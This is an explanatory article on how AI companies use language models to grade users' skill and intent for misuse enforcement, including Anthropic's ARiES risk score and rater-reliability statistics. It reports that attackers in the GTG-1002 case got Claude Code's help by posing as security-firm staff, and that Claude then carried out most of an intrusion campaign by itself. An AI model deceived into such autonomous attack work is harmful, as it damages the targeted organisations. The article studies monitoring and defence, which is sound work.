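# How reliable are language models at grading their own users' skill and intent?

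## Why do AI companies grade their users' skill and intent, and how is a grade judged?

Large language models are the AI systems behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, and behind coding tools that can run programs for a user. The companies that sell access to them forbid some uses, such as fraud, malware and planning violence, and now use language models for much of the monitoring for breaches. A model reads a user's prompts, a record of the tools the user had the AI run, or a summary of either. It then returns a judgment, such as that the request concerns malware, that the account belongs in a high harm tier, or that the user knows how to break into a network. Software may act on the judgment immediately, or an investigator may read it later and decide what to do.

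Some of these judgments are about the user more than the text. A rater is the person or model that assigns a grade. Sophistication is the technical skill the rater attributes to the user, which is different from how advanced the finished work looks. Intent is what the user means to do with the help, and the rater can grade it as benign, unclear or malicious. Enforcement is the action the company then takes against the user over suspected misuse, from a warning to a ban or a report to the authorities.

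Companies care about intent because many requests are dual-use, meaning that they could serve either a legitimate or a harmful purpose. In an example from *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025), a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website could be testing the site or running a click farm that defrauds advertisers, and the request alone doesn't show which. Companies use models to do the grading because there is too much text for staff to read. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) says its monitoring systems handle trillions of tokens (fragments of words), and the company banned accounts by the million in the first half of 2026.

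The case for grading skill is less obvious. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) notes that security teams typically rely on technical skill to assess threat actors, the people or groups that carry out or prepare attacks. The paper's own risk score for attackers, ARiES, includes a sophistication grade that Claude assigns.

### Requests, accounts and investigations

Grading happens at three stages, and the rater has very different evidence at each.

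Checks on a single request run during the conversation. Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) describes "classifiers", versions of Claude that are specially trained or prompted to each look for one type of violation. When a classifier detects a likely attempt to make spam or malware, the system can add instructions that steer Claude's answer, and in a narrow set of cases it can stop the answer. The February 2026 system card for OpenAI's coding model GPT-5.3-Codex describes a two-step version. A fast classifier decides whether the content is about cybersecurity. If it is, a slower reasoning model sorts it into low-risk dual use, high-risk dual use or harmful action.

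These are mostly grades of content. One exchange holds little evidence about the person, and the companies partly concede this by asking for evidence from outside the conversation. For example, classifiers may interrupt legitimate malware analysis, so Anthropic invites security professionals to prove who they are and describe their work through its *Cyber Verification Program* in return for less blocking.

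Scores for a whole account draw on a longer record. Microsoft, which resells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, scores customers for potential abuse by the frequency and severity of harmful content and by the "intentionality" of the behaviour. Repeated attempts to jailbreak a model, meaning to get around its safety rules, raise the score. A language model may then review a sample of the flagged material, so one model can check another's flag before any person sees the case. Employees may step in if the reviewing model's confidence is too low. OpenAI counts strikes against each account. It assesses the potential for harm and the "apparent intent of the user" through automated analysis, with manual review for certain high-risk cases.

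People lead the investigations. In August 2025 Anthropic published several cases in which its investigators had judged users' skill and intent and the company had banned the accounts. In one, a criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, to steal data from at least 17 organisations and extort them. In another, someone sold ransomware with advanced evasion features for $400 to $1,200 a package, but could not have written or repaired its core parts, such as the encryption, without Claude. A rater who looked only at the code would have overestimated the seller's skill. Investigators can also compare an account with outside material, such as industry reports and hacker forums, which a request-level classifier does not have.

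Request checks, account scores and investigators' judgments are based on different evidence. An accuracy figure for request checks is therefore of little use in assessing account scores, and neither kind of figure applies to a judgment that a trained investigator reached after days of reading.

### From detection to a ban at Anthropic

According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page, its investigations begin with detection through automated tools, the enforcement team, outside partners or public sources. Investigators then review the activity to understand what the actor was doing and how, and identify who is behind it where the evidence allows. They ban the accounts, use the findings to improve classifiers and policies, and share what they learned with governments and other companies when relevant. Attribution is the only step that Anthropic makes conditional on the evidence, so a ban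 does not depend on knowing the actor's identity.

Model-written summaries enter early in this process. The technique that Sumers and colleagues describe works in layers:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, into a few hundred. Its instructions ask for the user's intent, any real-world outcomes and details such as the languages used.
2. A model reads up to hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and writes a report on the overall pattern of use. The report includes an analysis of potential harms and cites representative interactions.
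3. The same report assigns a harm tier, following written definitions and examples, and the tier decides which accounts go to human review.
4. A reviewer reads the report. If the reviewer agrees that it points to a violation, he or she goes on to the cited prompts and a random sample of others. Confirmed violations lead to warnings or bans.

A model has therefore already described the user's intent before any person looks at the case. Anthropic staff compared summaries of single interactions with the originals and rated 96% of them accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, for judging harm. These ratings suggest that the summaries rarely invent or omit important details. They are weaker evidence about intent, because a summary can accurately report a user's claim to be testing his own website even if the claim is a lie.

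The evidence for the account-level reports is thinner. Sumers and colleagues call them highly reliable indicators of usage patterns but give no figure. They checked the harm tiers against the judgments of human reviewers who had already read the model's report, so those judgments were not independent of it. The random sample of prompts partly offsets this problem. The test also covered only one product, in which Claude operates a computer's mouse and keyboard, and the summarizer was Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024. Anthropic had extended the technique to harmful cyber use by August 2025, so the design is still relevant, though the percentages may not be.

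### What a grade can set off

According to OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* page, the company's penalties include warnings, limits on access and termination, and the choice depends partly on how severe the violation is and whether it is a repeat offence. The consequences of a wrong grade differ so much between uses that no single standard of proof can work for all of them.

Sorting cases for review requires the least accuracy. A false alarm takes a few minutes of a reviewer's time and some of a user's privacy, while a missed attacker may do great harm, so it makes sense to flag generously. OpenAI tuned its GPT-5.3-Codex monitor this way. On a deliberately difficult set of user prompts, the monitor caught 77.8% of those that experts had labelled high-risk or harmful, and only 37.1% of its flags were correct. These figures would be different on ordinary traffic. A flag that is wrong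 more often than right can still be good enough for deciding which cases to review first, but nobody should lose an account because of a flag alone.

A grade used to restrict a model must meet a higher standard, though a restriction can at least be reversed. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a setting for accounts that the company assesses as higher risk, in which the model refuses most of the dual-use security work it would otherwise do. Under OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, firms that build products on its models can lose access to a model during a review if suspicious activity passes a threshold. The suspension can cover an entire organisation if it has not given each of its users a separate identifier. OpenAI acknowledges that the system may occasionally flag legitimate security research. A moderate standard seems defensible for these restrictions if the review is quick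 and the appeal works.

A ban should rest on evidence that the user broke a rule, and a person should first check that evidence against the original conversation. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) explains that automated systems may pick up signals of concern "without fully capturing intent or nuance", so trained staff at OpenAI assess flagged accounts in context, and users can appeal. Microsoft typically gives customers a chance to explain or fix the behaviour before cutting them off, except in severe or recurring cases.

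A company can ban a user for what they did on the service, but reporting planned violence to the police requires a judgment about what the user may do next. In 2025, OpenAI's automated system detected the ChatGPT account of the person who later carried out the attack at Tumbler Ridge in Canada, and the case went to human review. OpenAI banned the account that June but did not contact the police because it saw no "credible and imminent planning", as O'Leary (2026), the company's vice president of global policy, later wrote to a Canadian minister. OpenAI has since loosened its criteria for police referrals so that a user need not have discussed the target, means and timing of an attack, and O'Leary wrote that the company would now refer the same account.

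A lower threshold for reporting can also harm people. *Closing the Reporting Gap* (2026), a legal article that favours mandatory reporting of serious threats, discusses the risk that police will visit people who have broken no law, and that an encounter between a startled person and an armed officer could end in serious harm. It proposes that experts screen the material first. Many existing reports avoid the problem because they don't depend on a grade of intent. Of the 15,079 child-safety reports that Anthropic made in the first half of 2026, 12,614 came from matching uploaded images against the digital fingerprints of known abuse material. Only 193 fell into the category that covers grooming, trafficking and imminent risk to a minor, where somebody has to interpret what a person is doing.

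### The vocabulary of a good grade

Psychologists and education researchers have studied rater errors for decades, mostly in the grading of essays, job performance and exams. Their terms apply reasonably well to the grading of accounts.

Reliability is how much repeated or independent gradings of the same case agree. If Claude reads an account's log twice and grades the intent as malicious the first time and unclear the second, the grade is unreliable, and what happens to the user depends on which grade the company happens to keep.

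Validity is how far a grade measures what it claims to measure and supports the decision based on it. Ten raters could all give the ransomware seller top marks for sophistication because the code was polished, and all be wrong. Even a correct grade lacks validity for a decision if it isn't relevant to that decision. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that sophistication is no longer a reliable signal of who is behind an operation. An accurate grade of skill is therefore weak evidence of whether an operation is the work of a state agency or a lone criminal.

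Severity is a rater's consistent tendency to grade higher or lower than others on the same cases, so each use of the term needs to state the direction. For intent, a severe rater leans towards malicious. For example, a model might call 40 accounts malicious where an expert, reading the same logs, calls 20 of them malicious and the other 20 unclear.

A halo effect occurs when one impression of a person affects grades on traits that should be judged separately. For example, a rater might grade a user who writes in fluent security jargon as highly skilled, perhaps correctly, and then grade their intent as malicious on no further evidence. This error would most hurt penetration testers, whom companies pay to attack their own systems.

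Rater drift is a change over time in how a rater grades the same material. For example, a company might replace its grading model in June, and the new model might grade accounts as malicious that the old one had graded as unclear in May, using identical logs. The written standard can also change. OpenAI has updated its policy on what counts as high-risk or harmful, and it cautions that the results of its attack tests on the GPT-5.3-Codex monitor reflect an earlier version of that policy. It also changed the monitor's configuration a few times during those tests.

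Calibration means adjusting a rater's grades to match the experts' scale, using cases that both have graded. If experts and Claude grade the same 300 accounts, and the ones Claude grades "malicious" are mostly ones the experts grade "unclear", the company can correct for the difference. It can also keep those 300 accounts as a fixed "anchor set" and regrade them whenever the model changes to detect drift. Calibration can correct only a consistent bias, so it doesn't help when a rater's grades vary at random. It also assumes that the experts agree with one another, and OpenAI lists expert disagreement over edge cases as a risk that remains even after training and calibration.

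Probability calibration, a separate matter despite the name, is how closely stated probabilities match outcomes. If a model gives each of a group of accounts an 80% chance of being malicious, about 80% of them should turn out to be malicious.

### Why 92% agreement can mean very little

For rare offences, the percentage of cases on which two raters agree is a badly misleading measure of reliability. If two raters read the same 100 accounts and each marks 5 as malicious, with only 1 account on both lists, they still agree on 92% of the accounts, because there are 91 that neither marked.

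| | Rater B: malicious | Rater B: not malicious | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Rater A: malicious | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Rater A: not malicious | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

The two raters agree on 92 of the 100 accounts, the 1 that both marked and the 91 that neither did. But two raters who each marked 5 accounts at random would agree on almost as many. Both would mark a given account with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025, and neither would mark it with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025. They would therefore agree with probability 0.905, or on 90.5 of the 100 accounts on average.

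Kappa is agreement after subtracting what chance would produce. It divides the agreement achieved beyond chance by the most that anyone could achieve beyond chance:

(0.92 − 0.905) / (1 − 0.905) = 0.015 / 0.095 ≈ 0.16

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce, so these raters did little better than chance. If they had shared 3 of the 5 accounts each marked as malicious, raw agreement would have risen only from 92% to 96%, while kappa would have risen from 0.16 to 0.58. Kappa also depends on how many accounts each rater marks as malicious. If each had marked 50 and they had still agreed on 92, kappa would be 0.84, because chance would account for only 50 of those agreements. A third rater who never marked any account as malicious would agree with either of the original two on 95 accounts, more than they agree on with each other, but kappa would be exactly 0.

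## How does Anthropic's risk score use Claude's grade of an attacker's skill?

The AI Risk Enablement Score (ARiES) is the only published risk score known to include a language model's grade of a user's technical skill. Guru and colleagues used ARiES, which runs from 0 to 100, to score 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They wanted to know which features of an attacker go with the most serious misuse of Claude, and concluded that skill is a weak guide. That conclusion depends on Claude having graded skill correctly, and they published very little that would let outsiders check the grades.

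Besides scoring each account, Anthropic summarized how the attacker had used Claude and matched the summary to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attack methods into 14 broad goals, called tactics, and several hundred specific techniques. This produced 13,873 observations, about 17 per account. Any technique that a summary left out is missing from the data.

### What goes into the score

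ARiES has three parts, and an account's total places it in a low, medium, high or critical tier.

| Part | Points | What it covers | Known sources of the grade |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Threat | 0–35 | Clarity of intent, sophistication, threat-intelligence signals, tactics for evading detection | Claude grades sophistication; the intelligence signals come from public and internal sources |
| Vulnerability | 0–35 | How far the model can enable the requested harm, and how risky the interface is | Programmatic access and coding tools such as Claude Code score highest, because they can automate actions |
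| Impact | 0–30 | Actual or potential real-world effects | Scores from safety classifiers, and investigators' assessments |

Claude grades sophistication from the user's prompts and use of tools. It considers the expertise the work requires, the operator's skill, whether the tools are custom-made or off the shelf, and the depth of capability. Only operator skill directly describes the user. The other three mostly describe the work, and a user can now get much of that from Claude, so the ransomware seller might still have scored well on them.

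Guru and colleagues do not say how many points the sophistication grade can contribute or which version of Claude assigned it. They also report no comparison with analysts' grades of the same accounts, which is the most serious omission for judging whether the grade is valid.

Anthropic's safety classifiers include versions of Claude, and their scores also count towards impact. The total would therefore still depend partly on models' judgment even if sophistication were removed.

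### Why the parts are added

Traditional formulas for cyber risk multiply threat, vulnerability and impact, so the result is zero if any of them is missing. This makes sense for judging whether a hypothetical attack is likely to succeed. Guru and colleagues wanted to identify who deserves the most attention from defenders, so they add the components of their score instead of multiplying them.

One of their examples is an attacker who plainly means harm and has used Claude to write working malware, but who has not deployed it as far as anyone knows. Suppose this account gets 28 points for threat, 27 for vulnerability and none for impact (the numbers are invented):

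Adding: 28 + 27 + 0 = 55

Multiplying: 28 × 27 × 0 = 0

The sum puts the account above the dataset's average of 46.8. With a product, the account would score no higher than one that had done nothing, and Anthropic would lose the chance to act before there was a victim.

Because the score is a sum, it can be high even when one of its components is missing. In another of their examples, an inexperienced user experimenting with a coding tool accidentally produces an exploit that could spread from machine to machine. The user has no harmful intent, but Anthropic would still want to see the case so that it can build safeguards. Under the published point limits, an account with no threat points could reach 65. That would be a good reason to examine what the model had done, but not to ban the user. Guru and colleagues describe the scores as measures of how concerning a case is, not as predictions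 that an attack will succeed.

Adding the parts also limits the effect of a wrong skill grade. If Claude overrates someone by 5 points, the total is 5 points too high, whatever the other two parts are. If the parts were multiplied, the same mistake would grow with the other two, so the error would be largest in the cases that already looked worst.

### What the correlations show

To test whether skill predicts risk, Guru and colleagues removed the sophistication grade from the total score and correlated it with the remainder. Otherwise, they would have been partly correlating the grade with itself. The correlation was 0.28, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect one. Squaring it gives about 0.08, so differences in graded skill account for roughly 8% of the variation in the rest of the score.

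The number of techniques an attacker used predicted the risk score no better, with a correlation of 0.27. It also varied little with skill. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026) reports that the least-skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The company attributes this small difference to AI now doing the highly technical work for whoever asks.

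That may well be true, but unreliable grading would produce the same pattern. Random error in either of two measurements weakens the correlation between them, by a known amount:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of one × reliability of the other)

If the sophistication grade had a reliability of 0.5 and the rest of the score 0.7, a true correlation of 0.47 would show up as 0.28. Nobody outside Anthropic knows the real reliabilities, so the low correlation could mean that skill matters little, that Claude grades it badly, or both. The gap between 16 and 20 techniques is ambiguous in the same way, because putting attackers in the wrong skill group would narrow it.

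The correlation also depends on which accounts were studied. Anthropic had banned all of them, and Guru and colleagues kept only those with enough detail to map onto ATT&CK. The sample therefore leaves out ordinary users, legitimate security professionals and attackers who left too little detail to map. Narrowing the range of people usually weakens a correlation, so 0.28 is a poor estimate of the correlation across all of Claude's users. A halo effect is at least one possible bias in the other direction, since the correlation would rise if obvious malice made Claude rate an attacker's skill more highly.

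Guru and colleagues then checked whether the skill grade had created the group of very high scorers. They ranked all 832 accounts twice, once by the full score and once by the score without sophistication. The two rankings had a Spearman correlation (a correlation between positions in a ranking) of 0.96, and the top six accounts stayed in the same order, which shows convincingly that the skill grade had not created the group.

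It would be easy to read 0.96 as a good mark for the grade itself. But the figure only shows that the grade has little influence on the ranking, and a meaningless grade with few points attached would have just as little. Suppose the rest of the score has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10 points across accounts, and someone adds a random number with a standard deviation of 3. The correlation between the score with and without the random number is:

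10 / √(10² + 3²) = 10 / √109 ≈ 0.96

If Anthropic had replaced Claude's judgments with random numbers of about the same size, the correlation between the rankings, and so their reported stability, would have been almost the same.

A constant bias also wouldn't show up in a ranking. If Claude graded every attacker's skill 5 points too high, the order would stay the same, but some accounts would move into a higher tier. The 0.96 is therefore reassuring about the order in which investigators might look at accounts, but it doesn't show whether any particular account belongs in the medium tier.

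### The GTG-1002 case

The most dangerous attacker in the dataset was GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a group it identified as sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group used Claude Code against roughly 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them.

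GTG-1002 received the maximum ARiES score of 100, but it used about as many techniques as dozens of medium-risk attackers: 30, across 13 tactics. Several low-risk attackers used more than 30. This case shows that counting techniques is not enough on its own to identify the worst offenders.

The group stood out because its operators built a system that let Claude Code run standard hacking tools and move from one stage of an intrusion to the next largely by itself. In one sequence Anthropic describes, Claude spent one to four hours scanning a target, finding a flaw, writing an exploit and using it to get in, while the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the attack. Anthropic estimates that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work across the campaign.

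The case is a much worse test of whether skill predicts danger. Guru and colleagues take it as evidence that orchestration has replaced skill as what separates high-risk attackers from low-risk ones. But Anthropic also described the group as well resourced and professionally coordinated, so its most dangerous attacker seems to have been capable. Building a system that can run most of an intrusion unattended is arguably itself a skill, and whether it raises the sophistication grade depends on how Claude interprets its instructions.

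GTG-1002's perfect score makes this more puzzling. The three parts have maximums of 35, 35 and 30, so a total of 100 requires full marks on each, presumably including sophistication. But Claude is supposed to consider custom tooling, and GTG-1002 relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools. Its custom work went into joining them together. Claude may have counted that work as custom tooling, or its general impression of a formidable attacker may have led it to give full marks.

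Claude grades sophistication partly from tool use, but Claude itself did most of the tool use in this campaign, so the grade may reflect its skill rather than the operators'. To grade the operators fairly, a rater would have to set aside hours of competent hacking by the AI and judge the people by the system they built and a few minutes of decisions. The same problem arises, less severely, in grading any user of a coding agent, and 80% of the attackers in the dataset misused Claude Code.

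GTG-1002's score of 100 does not independently confirm that ARiES works. Anthropic had published its account of the campaign seven months before the score, and investigators' views of the consequences are one of the score's inputs. A low score for GTG-1002 would have been an obvious failure. The score of 100 rules out that failure, but it is little evidence of how well ARiES ranks the other 831 accounts.

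### The rise from 33.5% to 56.1%

The share of attackers who scored medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months of the study to 56.1% in the second six months. Most of this increase was probably a shift from low to medium, because very few accounts score any higher. Verizon's *2026 DBIR*, its annual report on data breaches, used an earlier version of the dataset that covered 793 attackers over 11 months. Anthropic had rated less than 1% of them, or at most seven, high or critical.

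Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may have contributed to the rise, but also point to a change in what attackers ask for. From the first half of the year to the second, use of Claude to find accounts inside a network rose by 8.9% and automated data theft rose by 6.2%, while the development of malware and other attack resources fell by 12% and phishing fell by 8.6%. The typical attacker used Claude for 16 techniques in both periods. Guru and colleagues think more people with low or middling skill are using AI for live operations inside a victim's network, which only a much smaller group used to do.

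The technique figures are the best evidence that behaviour changed, because they don't depend on the skill grade. The changes they show are fairly small next to a 1.7-fold rise in the share of riskier attackers, but a modest increase in scores can move many accounts above the threshold if they were bunched just below it. If ARiES scores followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 points, an average increase of about 6 points would produce the entire rise.

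The average could rise by a few points without any change in the attackers. One part of the score rates how far the model can enable the requested harm, so a more capable Claude could raise that part for an identical request. Verizon lists the number of detection hits among the signals in Anthropic's risk rating, though it doesn't call the rating ARiES. If those hits count towards the score, better detectors would raise scores directly as well as catching different people. A change in the grading model could also look like a rise in risk.

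In Guru and colleagues' interpretation, attackers moved towards riskier activity without having to become more skilled. The sophistication grade matters most for this claim, even though it has little effect on the ranking. If Claude mistakes capable attackers for beginners because they let the AI do the typing, then some of the attackers graded "low-skill" in live operations were in fact capable.

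### From banned accounts to new detectors

Anthropic had already banned all 832 accounts, and the study doesn't present ARiES as the reason for any of the bans. Guru and colleagues write that Anthropic is now expanding its classifiers and its probes (detectors that read a model's internal activity) to catch techniques that go with high ARiES scores. It is also developing ways to detect behaviour that ATT&CK doesn't cover well, such as an AI carrying out many steps of an attack without a person involved.

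The technique most strongly associated with high scores was lateral movement, which means moving from one compromised machine to others on the same network. The 54 attackers who used Claude for it had an average score of 56.4, nearly 10 points above the overall average. Part of this gap probably comes from how the score is built, because an attacker already moving around a victim's network is likely to get more points for impact. Accessing other machines remotely, stealing stored passwords and planting web shells (hidden programs that give control of a server) were also three to five times more common among the highest-risk attackers than in the whole group.

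An inaccurate skill grade probably did little harm at this step. The ranking hardly changes without the grade, so the list of techniques associated with a high rank should hardly change either.

The lack of innocent users in the data is a bigger problem. Penetration testers also move between machines (lateral movement) and extract stored passwords. The ARiES study can show that a technique is more common among high-scoring attackers than low-scoring ones, but not what fraction of the people who ask Claude about lateral movement are attackers, and a detector's false alarms depend on that fraction. To address this, Anthropic sends the riskier dual-use work through its Cyber Verification Program. Some outside check of this kind is necessary, because GTG-1002's operators got Claude's help by claiming to work for legitimate security firms.

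Detecting orchestration may not distinguish the most dangerous attackers from others for long. In September 2026, Anthropic reported that the way GTG-1002 operated had spread to every class of attacker it investigated, from state services to individuals. Anyone can now download frameworks such as PentAGI that provide much of the same automation, so an elaborate automated system is becoming weaker evidence that its user had the skill to build it.

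## Can a language model tell how skilled a user is?

Anthropic has published no comparison of Claude's skill grades with experts' grades, but other researchers have tested how well language models infer people's skill from their writing. They studied office workers, students, shoppers and chatbot users, not attackers. Most of these researchers wanted to pitch an assistant's answers at the right level, where a mistake makes an explanation too simple or too dense, so they didn't need the accuracy that banning a user would require. Their experiments still suggest that a person's messages usually contain little evidence of skill. In some of the tests, giving everyone the same grade would have been more accurate than using the models' grades.

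### What counts as skill?

Sophistication could mean a user's knowledge of the subject, their ability to carry out an operation, the money and people available to them, or the quality of their tools. These often go together, but a lecturer may understand intrusions without ever having attempted one, and a rich beginner can buy excellent tools.

Security teams have a standard seven-level scale for attackers' skill, which the standards body OASIS (2025) publishes as part of STIX 2.1, a format for exchanging information about threats. OASIS treats skill as separate from resources, because a highly skilled attacker may have very little money and an unskilled one may be backed by organised crime. But the top two levels mix skill with resources. "Innovators" are typically well-funded professionals working in teams, and "strategic" actors are states, so a lone attacker without money fits neither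 description, however skilled they are.

Researchers who study chatbots mostly use five levels of user skill. *Speaking the Right Language* (Palta, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2025) defines them by how well a person knows the topic of a conversation. *Clarify User Expertise* (Cao and Huang, 2026) uses the Dreyfus model, a 1980 theory of how people acquire skills.

| Scale | Levels | What mainly separates the levels |
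| --- | --- | --- |
| STIX | None, minimal, intermediate, advanced, expert, innovator, strategic | Whether the attacker runs other people's tools, understands them, builds new ones or finds unknown flaws |
| Palta and colleagues | Novice, beginner, intermediate, proficient, expert | How specific the person's questions are, and how well they use the field's terms and concepts |
| Dreyfus model | Novice, advanced beginner, competent, proficient, expert | Whether the person follows rules step by step, makes plans or acts on intuition |

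A grade on one scale doesn't convert into a grade on another. The lecturer would be an expert on Palta and colleagues' scale but would have no obvious place on the STIX scale. In ARiES, Claude's instructions for grading sophistication cover both the operator's skill and whether the tools are custom-made, so they mix the two approaches.

Making tools was a sensible sign of skill when people had to write their own, but the ransomware seller could now fit two STIX levels. The product suggests "advanced", where actors can create their own tools. The seller's dependence on Claude suggests "minimal", two levels lower, where actors rely on others to develop their tools and often don't fully understand them. The grade could depend on whether an AI counts as one of the "others", which OASIS doesn't specify.

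### Grading a single message

Cao and Huang tested whether a model grades a user consistently. They showed GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, each exam question five times, as if a user had just sent it, and asked for the user's level of expertise or "unknown". Agreement among the five runs, measured by kappa, was 0.41 on difficult questions from 14 academic subjects and 0.31 on school science questions. On the school science questions, the model answered "unknown" 83% of the time.

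These questions came from test datasets rather than real users, so the experiment can measure only the reliability of the grades, not their accuracy. "Unknown" was arguably the best answer available, since a student and a professor could both send the same question.

In one method, Cao and Huang sampled several grades and kept the most common. This raised kappa to 0.85 on the academic questions, but they call the improvement an artefact of voting. A company could use the same method to make its skill grades look reliable without learning anything more about its users.

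Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Passive Expertise-Based Personalization Enough*, used 1,198 questions that real users had asked an AI assistant for business software. Of these, 781 came from known intermediates and 417 from known experts. A model graded each question as coming from a novice (0), an intermediate (1) or an expert (2). Perfect grades would have averaged 1 for the intermediates and 2 for the experts. The model underrated both groups, with averages of 0.431 for intermediates and 0.528 for experts. It placed experts, on average, about halfway between novice and intermediate.

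Li and colleagues conclude from the statistical significance of the difference that their measures distinguish the two groups effectively. For the model's grade, this is much too generous. With so many questions, even a tiny difference can be significant. They report a p-value (the probability of so large a difference arising by chance) below 0.05 but not below 0.001, which puts the t-statistic between about 1.96 and 3.3. The size of the gap follows from that:

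gap in standard deviations = t × √(1/781 + 1/417) ≈ 0.061t, or between 0.12 and 0.20

Given one randomly chosen question from an expert and one from an intermediate user, the model would grade the expert's question higher only about 53 to 56% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for random guessing.

Counting the software's technical terms separated the groups more clearly. But experts averaged only 0.19 such terms per question, so at least four in five of their questions contained none.

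### Does a longer record help?

A user's account usually holds many messages. Watanabe and Ishimaru (2026), in *Can AI Guess What You Know*, gave seven models more than seven years of a company's Slack messages. The models picked out terms for skills and technologies and estimated how well each person knew them. Then 27 of those people rated their own knowledge of the same terms from 0 to 100, without seeing the models' estimates.

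Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash came closest, with a mean error of 21 points, and Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by 23. Two Claude models were off by 27 and 28, and three OpenAI models by about 33. If the self-ratings were spread evenly between 0 and 100, a rater who always answered 50 would be off by 25 points on average, a smaller error than five of the seven models had.

Some of the error probably comes from the instructions. The people rated their own knowledge, but the models rated how much evidence of it they had found, with the lowest level meaning "insufficient evidence of knowledge". A programmer who never mentioned databases on Slack would get the lowest grade for databases. A model grading a user from an account log could easily make the same mistake, because the user may have had no reason to show what they know.

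The participants had written between 3 and 10,819 messages each. Errors were large for people with only a few messages, but beyond that they didn't fall systematically as the number grew. Watanabe and Ishimaru suggest this is because a lot of office chat is acknowledgement and coordination, and people know many things they never write about at work. The result may be too pessimistic for logs from a coding tool, which contain more technical work than Slack does.

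Self-ratings are also a doubtful standard. *RecQuest* (Kostric, Gadiraju and Balog, 2026) tested people's knowledge directly. Before each of 515 conversations with a shopping assistant, the participant judged 30 factual statements about the product, such as a bicycle or a digital camera. Test scores correlated only weakly with self-rated expertise. This matters for most research on inferring skill, because a model can agree with people's self-ratings and still be wrong about their skill.

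Kostric and colleagues called the bottom fifth of scorers novices, the top fifth experts and everyone else intermediate. They asked two models, GPT-4.1 mini and Llama 3.3, to grade participants from the conversations, using several prompts. The models were right between 21% and 49% of the time. Two smaller models the researchers trained on 310 of the conversations reached 52%. About three-fifths of the participants were intermediate by definition, so a rater who always answered "intermediate" would have been right about 60% of the time.

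Accuracy is a harsh measure here, because a rater can score higher by ignoring novices and experts. On macro-F1, which gives the three groups equal weight, the best model scored 0.38 and random guessing would score about 0.31, so the conversations did contain some information about skill. Experts named nine specific product features per conversation on average, and novices named about seven. That difference is too small to identify an individual's skill level, and Kostric and colleagues acknowledge that talkativeness, language proficiency and personality also affect how people write.

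This is the best of these studies on validity because it used a test as its standard. Knowing about running shoes is very different from knowing how to attack a network, and a hacker's messages may reveal more about their skill than a shopper's do. But nobody has published an equivalent test for hackers.

In a much larger study, Palta and colleagues had GPT-4 Turbo grade users on a five-level scale in 25,033 conversations with Bing Copilot, the chatbot in Microsoft's search engine. It labelled 64% of them novices and under 2% experts. To check the labels, three of the researchers graded 50 conversations each by hand. They found the five levels very hard to tell apart, so they used only beginner, intermediate and expert. The model's labels, reduced to the same three levels, agreed with theirs at least 70% of the time.

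The 70% agreement may be only a little better than chance. If "beginner" covers the two lowest levels, it accounts for about 77% of the model's labels. If the researchers' labels had the same spread, chance alone would produce 62% agreement, and 70% would mean a kappa of only about 0.2. The researchers also judged the same text as the model, without knowing the users' real skill. Each researcher read a different 50 conversations, so the check doesn't show how often they would have agreed with one another. A company that asks a model for a five-level grade may be asking for distinctions that people can't make from the same text.

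The models in all these studies are older than the ones companies now use. Newer models may well make better use of the evidence of a user's skill, but they can't detect knowledge that the user never showed.

### Asking questions and watching people type

If the text contains too little evidence of a user's skill, a system can collect more. Cao and Huang built one that asks the user an average of 1.2 rounds of questions about the topic before grading them. Using GPT-4o, it chose the correct level out of five in 77% of cases on the academic questions and 87% on the school science questions. Without these rounds of questions, the same model was right 16 to 20% of the time, about as often as guessing would be.

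Another model played the users in that test, with instructions describing a Dreyfus level and listing the concepts each user was supposed to know. When ten graduate students played the users, accuracy was 69% and 77%. The students also worked from descriptions of the levels, and the grading system used a checklist drawn from the same theory. The test therefore shows that the system can recognise someone acting out a level. Real people don't match the descriptions so neatly, so accuracy with them would probably be lower.

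The experiment also shows that grades can become more valid without becoming more reliable. Without questions, DeepSeek V4-Pro's grades on the academic set had a kappa of 0.58 and an accuracy of 20%. Asking questions raised accuracy to 77%, while kappa fell slightly to 0.51.

Questions would work less well on people who have a reason to lie. A beginner would struggle to fake expert answers without help, though another chatbot could supply them, and an expert can easily fake ignorance. So good answers are some evidence of skill, but bad answers from a suspected attacker are almost no evidence of a lack of skill.

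Park, Tark and Gong (2026), in *ExPerT*, looked for evidence harder to fake. They recorded how 40 people, mostly university students, typed 1,270 questions about chemistry, computer science and business, including pauses between keys and use of backspace. A model estimated the participants' self-rated expertise on each question, on a scale of 1 to 5. Its mean error was 0.49 from the text alone, 0.79 from the typing alone and 0.40 from both.

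These are the best results in this literature. More than half of the questions came from self-described novices, so answering "novice" every time would have produced an error of about 0.95. Four methods adapted from earlier research, including Palta and colleagues', did worse, with errors between 1.16 and 1.35.

The main reason for caution is that, with each question, the model saw ten others from the same student, along with the student's own ratings of their expertise. It could learn that a particular student usually called themselves a beginner, and in one case its stated reasoning included this. The error rose when the examples came from other people. A company investigating an account has no honest self-ratings from the user. Typing data is missing when someone pastes text or sends requests from a program, and using it can penalise people with motor impairments.

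### Whose skill does the transcript show?

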